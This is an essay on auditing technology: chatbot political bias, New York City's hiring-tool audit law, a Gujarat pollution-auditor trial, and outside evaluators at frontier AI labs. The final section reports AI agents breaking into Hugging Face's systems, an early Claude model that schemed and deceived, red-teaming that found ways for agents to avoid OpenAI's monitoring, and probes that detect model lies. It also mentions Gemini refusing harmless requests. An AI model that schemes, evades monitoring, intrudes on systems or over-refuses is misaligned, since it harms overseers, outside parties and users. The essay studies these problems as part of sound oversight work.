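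In one week before the 2026 midterms, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations, or roughly one in 50 of those about elections. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters know least about these contests, so a slanted answer might well have more influence there than in a Senate race.

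### Google's image pause and other responses

Google made the quickest change in response to users. In February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini began making images of people, users posted images it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of non-white American Founding Fathers. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

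Google almost certainly paused the feature because of users' complaints, since it did so within days and began by admitting the fault. But critics could point to historical errors that nobody defended, which is rarely possible with slanted text. The pause also removed the feature without fixing it, and Google did not begin restoring it until late August, with a new image model and at first only for paying users.

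It is harder to say who prompted the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025. The American ratings study came out in May of that year, and a presidential order against "woke AI" followed in July. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. But Anthropic had reported on political bias with each new model since February, before the study and the order, and had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. The political pressure may explain why Anthropic published a comparison with its rivals that November, but not why it began testing.

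Schaul's test is the closest thing to a retest of the 2025 ratings study. OpenAI ranked as the most slanted and Google as the most balanced both times, although OpenAI had announced its 30% improvement in between. The 2026 test used shorter answers, newer models and one reporter instead of 10,000 respondents, so it can't show whether OpenAI's slant shrank. But it suggests that a year of unflattering publicity hadn't led OpenAI to catch up with Google. Hall told the Post that he had expected the other companies to have caught up by then.

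### The federal government as a customer

President Trump signed the order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. Its introduction included a complaint about an unnamed AI model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. Users' 2024 complaints about Gemini had evidently influenced federal policy.

The order applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the memo that puts it into effect, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model that leans left by accident might not break that rule, though an agency could still decide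 that it isn't neutral.

The memo sets no passing score. In every new request for a language model, agencies must ask the vendor for its usage policy, summary documentation about the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results and methods of bias tests, and the memo suggests testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's. Each agency decides whether to request these results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors must measure and disclose political bias.

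The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter on the two principles in May. Contracts should let an agency end the deal if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

A government may reasonably choose what it buys, and an agency that answers the public's questions has good reason to avoid a partisan chatbot. Government contracts also give officials a power over developers that newspapers lack. But officials have a stake in how bias is judged, because many political questions are about them. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. A vendor that doesn't know what will count as bias may decide it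 is safest to favour whoever is in office.

There is little sign that most vendors have done so. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. Brookings still called the prospect of pressure on chatbots to lean conservative alarming, because it would undermine trust in them.

### Competing private monitors

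No one can judge political slant neutrally, which is the best argument for leaving the job to private monitors. Any single official test would turn one view of fairness into a requirement. Several monitors with different politics and published methods let readers see which conclusions depend on the method. Conservative campaigners, academics and Democratic survey respondents have all found that chatbots tend to lean left, and their agreement is far more convincing than any one group's finding. The Post ranked OpenAI's model as the most slanted despite having a content partnership with the company. If monitors disagree about what balance means, developers can offer different products and users can choose between them.

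The case against outside monitoring is that many monitors want a particular result and none can make a developer act on it. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has accused chatbots of favouring left-wing sources in several studies, Fox News reports. In one test it asked chatbots to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more to blame for the 2025 government shutdown. MRC Free Speech America (2025), the group's free speech project, called its prompts "entirely neutral". The wording is calm, but a chatbot that follows the instruction has to blame one party, so the test can't detect a balanced answer. Left-wing groups could easily write questions with the same flaw.

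Developers can also cite whichever test makes them look best. Anthropic can point to its 99% figure and OpenAI to its 0.01%, and both can dismiss a newspaper's results as unlike real use. Users may not push chatbots towards balance either. According to Hall, respondents in the ratings study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. But Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a chatbot will often agree with a user who says which side they are on, and many people will never notice the slant in an answer they like.

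The objection about power is stronger than the one about partisanship. Readers can discount a partisan monitor if they can see its prompts, but they can't make OpenAI release its test. A government could require vendors to publish their prompts, answers and grading instructions, and leave the grading to rival monitors so that it wouldn't have to decide what counts as fair. The budget office's memo lets an agency ask to see a vendor's bias tests, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

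## Hiring software in New York City: audits paid for by the audited

New York City goes further than the federal memo on chatbots by requiring employers to publish bias test results for some of their hiring software. Local Law 144 forbids an employer to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

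The law covers programs that score résumés, rank candidates or recommend whom to interview. Most employers lease these tools from a developer, but the city regulates only the employers, because many developers operate outside its jurisdiction.

The audit is compulsory, but private firms do the testing. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains that auditors don't need the city's approval. Auditors count as independent if they had no part in making, selling or using the tool, don't work for the employer or the developer, and have no financial stake in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

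### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest rate for any group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the men and 36 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

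US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This is the four-fifths rule, which the federal employment regulator calls "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't guarantee that the practice is legal. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool, unless another discrimination law prohibits it.

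City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the detailed rules, illustrates the calculation with a sample audit. These are four of its 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

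The ratio for Native American women is just below four-fifths and the ratio for Black men is just above it, but the evidence of a real disadvantage is stronger for Black men. Advancing one more Native American woman would have raised her group's ratio to 0.90. If the tool treated Black and white men alike, a gap as large as the one between them would appear in only about one audit in 70, although comparing 14 groups makes it more likely that some gap this large will appear by chance.

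Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on only a few people, but it can also hide the same small groups every year. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of their ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

### What the ratio cannot show

For tools that give scores, the impact ratio may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.92, which looks fine, and the audit would report only that figure. But if the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.43.

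The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in any large sample. A low ratio doesn't reveal its cause, because the groups of applicants may have differed in experience or qualifications. The required tests leave out age and disability.

Applicants can't compare even an accurate ratio with the same figure for human recruiters, because employers don't have to publish one. An applicant who avoids a tool with a ratio of 0.75 may end up with a more biased manager. Applicants may not be able to avoid the tool anyway, because the law only lets them ask for another selection process, and the employer can refuse.

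### How many employers posted audits

In autumn 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as job seekers might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice that they used an automated tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

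The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have posted one. The students also missed at least two audits, which employers supplied when the researchers followed up by email. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

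Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that gives a résumé scorer 40% of the weight, and an interview and a writing test 30% each, would need an audit, but it could avoid one by swapping the weights of the score and the interview. Applicants can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered the follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The employment lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that a company can "unilaterally opt out" by reaching that conclusion.

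Civil society groups had warned the city about this before it finished the rules, according to Groves and colleagues (2024) in *Auditing Work*. The groups asked the city to stop limiting the law to tools that "substantially assist" a decision, but industry commenters wanted to keep the limit, and the city kept it.

Employers that accept that the law covers them may still have reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a new violation, so the theoretical maximum is about $547,500 a year. But a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant sue or attract the federal regulator, which might cost far more. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas,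 though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so it took them hundreds of hours of searching to find 116 audits in 44 reports. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

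Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, where only nine of 386 ratios were that low, because each audit can report many ratios. An audit that reports every group has 23: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If one ratio in 43 is low, as in that collection, and the low ones are scattered at random, about 40% of such audits will include at least one.

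The quality of the data is a more serious problem. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. In some cases the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will give every large group a ratio near 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

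The real records used in an audit can also come mostly from other companies. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and others that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses of tools made by the developer HireVue. Pooling gives small employers a larger sample, but it can hide one company's unusually strict cutoff. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

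Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason but don't have to estimate how the missing data might affect the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, giving the women a ratio of 0.9, and another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.64 if the tool had rejected them all, and the women's selection rate would be higher than the men's if it had advanced them all.

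Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the real audits. In the worst case, where everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. These results show that a reported ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8, though they don't show how many tools fell short.

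One auditor nevertheless announced that tools had "passed", including some for which the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

### The client's data and the client's money

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Many of the auditors had struggled to get data. The employer has to arrange the audit, but the developer often holds the records and may refuse to release them, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described being "aggressive" with a developer to get what the audit required.

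A client that does hand over data can influence the result by choosing what to include. The city has no specific rule about which records an audit must cover, though an employer that uses only one region or period should explain why in its summary. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though the auditor said they would never do this. Others said auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city prohibits. One client with no records of its applicants' sex had assumed that half were women.

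Auditors also need clients to hire them again. Some interviewees sold the same clients advice on managing AI, which two of them described as more lucrative than the audits. A 2002 US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and some interviewees thought the rules for auditors of hiring software should be equally strict. Others argued that working closely with a client helps it keep better records, which improves the audit. That argument is reasonable for a company that wants to find faults, but it doesn't help outsiders tell such a company from one that wants a clean report.

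None of these studies proves that fees changed an audit's result. Most audits on public websites would be favourable if auditors softened their findings, but also if they reported honestly and their clients published only the favourable ones. By contrast, Buolamwini and Gebru, who audited face analysis software without being paid by its makers, chose their own photographs and didn't need the companies' permission to publish.

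### The city's enforcement

Enforcement has depended largely on complaints from people who often cannot tell that anything is wrong. The city's guide asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but an applicant who never received a notice may not know that the employer used a tool.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential violations, because outsiders can't easily establish which tools the law covers.

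DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints and checked on employers. The Comptroller's summary, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the agency had particular trouble spotting violations when an employer hadn't disclosed its use of AI or posted an audit, which is when applicants most need someone else to investigate.

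Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and so stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

### Whether tools or hiring improved

None of these studies shows that the law made a hiring tool less biased or improved any group's chances of getting a job. Gerchick and colleagues had the best chance of finding out when they looked for audits from consecutive years, but they could match only 13 of their 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they couldn't reveal a change. Others used newer data or a mixture of old and new. The reports often omitted whether the developer had altered the tool between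 audits, so a higher ratio could reflect a better tool or just different applicants.

Developers may have fixed some faults before audits were published. An employer can see a poor result privately, press the developer for changes and post only the later audit, so the improvement would not appear in the public record. This is plausible because some of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed advised clients on reducing bias, but no before-and-after figures show how often it worked.

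The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using automated tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Dropping the tools reduces any harm they were doing, but discrimination falls only if the people who replace them are fairer than the tools were.

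The law also had smaller benefits. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, concludes that it "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer, but credits it with establishing a standard test. Auditors also said that some clients had adopted wider safeguards for their AI systems, though several of these auditors sold help with such safeguards and so had a commercial reason to say this. Still, an employer that measures its selection rates for the first time learns something useful.

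### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers much better evidence of what happens when auditors depend on the companies they inspect. Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year test in which some plants instead had randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool. These plants couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and their auditors didn't risk losing a plant's business by reporting high emissions.

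Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new arrangement were more truthful and falsely reported a much smaller share of plants as meeting the standard. The plants audited this way then cut their pollution.

The fall in pollution is the most important result, because auditors could have reported more honestly without plants polluting any less, just as an audit can report an accurate impact ratio without the hiring tool changing. The trial also had a comparison group of plants under the old system. New York has no such group because its law took effect for every covered employer at once. The trial changed who chose the auditors and who paid them at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more.

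The trial is strong evidence that auditors can become more honest when their income no longer depends on pleasing the company they inspect. This probably applies to hiring software too, where auditors have the same reason to keep clients happy. If New York adopted the Gujarat model, employers or developers would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the city would randomly assign an auditor to each tool.

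But independent payment would solve only one of New York's problems. Employers could still decide that their tools weren't covered, and developers could still withhold records or supply a flattering selection. Unlike a pollution inspector, who can return to a plant and measure again, a second auditor can't check an impact ratio without the applicants' records, so the city would have to guarantee access to them. The city would also need a list of the tools in use before it could assign auditors.

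The effect on pollution may carry over to New York even less well. Gujarat's regulator ran the scheme and had emission limits to enforce, so plants probably cut pollution because they expected honest reports of violations to have consequences. New York has no minimum impact ratio, and the agency that receives complaints about missing audits can't penalise an employer for a bad result. More honest auditing might therefore lower the published ratios without making the tools fairer, unless applicants or other regulators acted on the figures.

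The trial is therefore evidence for a well-designed public scheme that uses private auditors, not for monitoring without the state. An industry association or a charity could make auditors more independent by setting up its own pool and assigning them at random. But it couldn't compel companies to join, and those that expected bad results would be the most likely to stay out. A voluntary pool for auditing frontier AI companies would have the same weakness.

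## Auditors inside frontier AI companies: access, time and independence

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, let some outsiders test their systems, mostly without any law requiring it. These testers can see unreleased models and internal records that the people monitoring chatbots and image generators never saw. But the company chooses the testers, limits their access and usually has some say over what they publish. It can also refuse to have a model tested. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

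### Tests before and between releases

OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, it named three private organisations that had tested its models: Pattern Labs; METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own; and Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme (secretly work against the people in charge of them). For o3, the testers received early versions as well as the candidates for release. For GPT-5, outside tests covered deception, hacking, planning biology experiments and working for long periods without supervision.

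METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader review, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which included only the non-public details that the companies had approved. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

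Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a dangerous model could do harm before outsiders see it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper. The first two points hold regardless, because testing a finished model can't show how the company used earlier versions.

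### Working on the company's premises

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company, using its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give such evaluators the same access as employees, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September.

OpenAI had already given outsiders access once, after a July incident in which AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

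In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot programme: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The table compares the terms of the investigation with the pilot's terms, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Transluce pilot | Apollo pilot |
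|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Approved staff, six weeks from early December | Six people, four months |
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| Access | Over 1,000 unredacted transcripts | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Models in training, testing and internal use, under limited rules of access |
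| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Apollo can publicly explain its conditions and limits |

The inquiry's terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the researchers couldn't judge how well the company had handled the breach. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the researchers also couldn't query the main model involved. They could read what its agents had done, but not test whether the model would do it again under slightly different conditions.

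OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. It also gave other feedback, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, though readers can't check this. They were positive about the arrangement overall and praised OpenAI for giving them the data and unusually generous usage limits.

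Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has more time, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits on its access might leave Apollo unable to say whether the models could act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. An inconclusive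 report would still be informative if Apollo could explain which missing access prevented a conclusion.

### Control over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But in private negotiations, both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

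Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts it made.

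The two companies' positions differ in how much control a company has over the report. A right to sign it off lets a company block an unwelcome conclusion. A right to remove secrets is narrower, but it can still weaken a conclusion by removing the evidence for it. For example, if an evaluator found that a company monitors only one in ten of its training runs, the company could call that figure a trade secret, even though it is also the finding. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that this kind of overlap between secrets and findings had led to arguments and redactions.

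OpenAI's principles for assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The Gender Shades auditors gave companies similar notice but kept control of publication.

### Payment and selection

METR and Transluce took no payment from OpenAI for their work there, although OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. Anthropic chose Faculty, a commercial firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic pays Faculty and that the company conceded this wasn't how such work should be arranged.

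An evaluator that refuses payment has one less reason to please the company, but if it wants to return, it still needs the company to invite it back. OpenAI also screens each member of Transluce's team. It has good reason to check for security risks and conflicts of interest, but evaluators may avoid nominating people they expect it to reject. The Gujarat trial made pollution auditors more honest by changing both who paid them and who assigned them, so refusing payment may not be enough on its own.

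Evaluators can also be biased against the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in that movement worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so a sceptic might suspect evaluators with those ties of exaggerating dangers, just as one might suspect a paid consultant of playing them down. As with tests of political slant, evaluators with different outlooks would help, provided they could examine the same evidence.

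### Changes that followed outside findings

Few public examples show a company changing a model or its release because of an outside finding. Perhaps the clearest is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely dealt with the underlying fault.

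This is good evidence that Apollo found a serious problem, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering result. It is weaker evidence that Apollo caused the change. Anthropic said its own tests of the early version had shown similar problems, so it might have fixed them anyway.

Another audit tested a company's safeguards rather than a model. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes three weeks of testing with deep access. Two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI said that month that it now monitored all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. This closed the gap the researchers had identified, but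 the Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI a strong reason to improve its monitoring.

Other work has probably had some influence that outsiders can't measure. OpenAI's report on the breach drew partly on the outside inquiry, and Apollo has worked with the company to test training methods meant to prevent scheming. As with the hiring audits, there may be no public record of a fault that the company fixes before publication.

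### An experiment on what auditors need

Debates about auditing often treat access to a model's internals as the main thing an auditor lacks. Goyal, Cen and Ho, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, tested this in November 2026 by varying three resources at once:

- **Access:** only the model's answers, then the probabilities or raw scores behind them, then the values computed in its hidden layers (the stages between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.
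- **Data:** the number of queries the auditor could make, or of transcripts it could study.
- **Computing power:** the size of the auditor's own detection program, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

The detection program, called a probe, is a small neural network. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on examples with known answers, then scored them on examples not used in training. They ran each combination of resources 64 times, varying the data samples and the probes' starting values.

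They chose three audit tasks. In the first, the probe estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 15 percentage points. The experiment used 1,650 small classifiers trained to have gaps of different sizes, and allowed the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

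The second task is to detect manipulated evidence. Suppose an auditor asks how a bank's model treats one applicant. The model rejects the applicant, but the bank sends the auditor the model's approval of a similar applicant. The probe has to detect whether the response belongs to the query. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers for this task and made the fakes hard to spot by choosing similar cases with the opposite result.

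In the third task, the probe is used to tell whether a chatbot's reply is a lie. The experiment used four publicly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the main test, the models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. A false answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and normally got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

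The last two rows of this table give the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen fake or lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection would give 1.

| Task | More data | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Cuts the error by 4 to 10 points with larger probes | Cuts the error by 2 to 10 points | Cuts the error by 1 to 3 points |
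| Manipulated evidence | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Raises the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further one adds 0.01 or less |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's answers, which the auditor can already see. The main difficulty is getting enough of them. If approval rates are near 50%, an estimate of the gap from 50 people in each group will typically be off by around 10 points by chance. With 5,000 in each group, the typical error is about one point. Looking inside the model reduces this error much less than collecting more answers does.

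Seeing only the model's answers did not help the auditor detect manipulated evidence, however many answers it had, because fake answers are plausible. The model's internal values contain traces of the input that produced them, and adding the layer nearest the input improved detection even when the probe had already seen the later layers. A dishonest developer could try to fake these values too, but it would have to make several layers consistent with one another. Even with full access, the average score was well short of reliable detection.

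### Trading one resource for another

Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can trade some of one for more of the other and do the job equally well. They show this with a level curve, a line joining combinations of the two resources that produce the same score. If the curve slopes, the resources can partly replace each other, but if it runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't change the score.

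In lie detection, thirty times as much data almost made up for having no access to a hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it scored 0.98. Extra data could fully replace the hidden layers for Mistral's model, but not for the other three.

A company that refuses to show a fairness auditor its model's internals could therefore offer a large number of free queries instead, which would probably help the auditor more. But if the company provides only yes-or-no answers, it has no such substitute to offer an auditor trying to detect manipulated evidence. The Hugging Face inquiry involved a similar trade, since the researchers received many transcripts but couldn't query the main model.

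The probes did worse when the auditor didn't know what kind of lie to expect. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model changed its answer because the user seemed to have harmful intentions, two of the probes did no better than guessing. More data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and for some lies more access did too, probably because the probes learned details specific to their training examples. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues more generally that giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee useful results.

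The experiment doesn't show how much access an auditor of a frontier company needs. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data. Goyal and colleagues had thousands of examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, but auditors of a frontier model may use far more computing power to run the model itself. They also didn't test access to training data, company documents or a model's weights.

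Those omissions matter because deeper access can reveal faults that the experiment didn't test for. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team limited to the API did not.

### The case for limiting access

AI companies mainly worry about trade secrets. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival, deliberately or not. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

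Both measures would have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator with a colleague listening. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder for the same people to compare them, and experienced evaluators are scarce. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include a waiting period before an evaluator moves to a rival, which would protect secrets without an observer in the room.

Privacy and security are also reasonable concerns. Transcripts can contain users' personal information, and a report on an unfixed weakness could help attackers. Goyal and colleagues note that even API access has allowed outsiders to extract training data, work out features of a model's design and get around its safeguards. But these risks differ and don't justify the same restrictions. A company can remove names from transcripts to protect users, and the usual practice of notifying the company privately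 would cover unfixed weaknesses.

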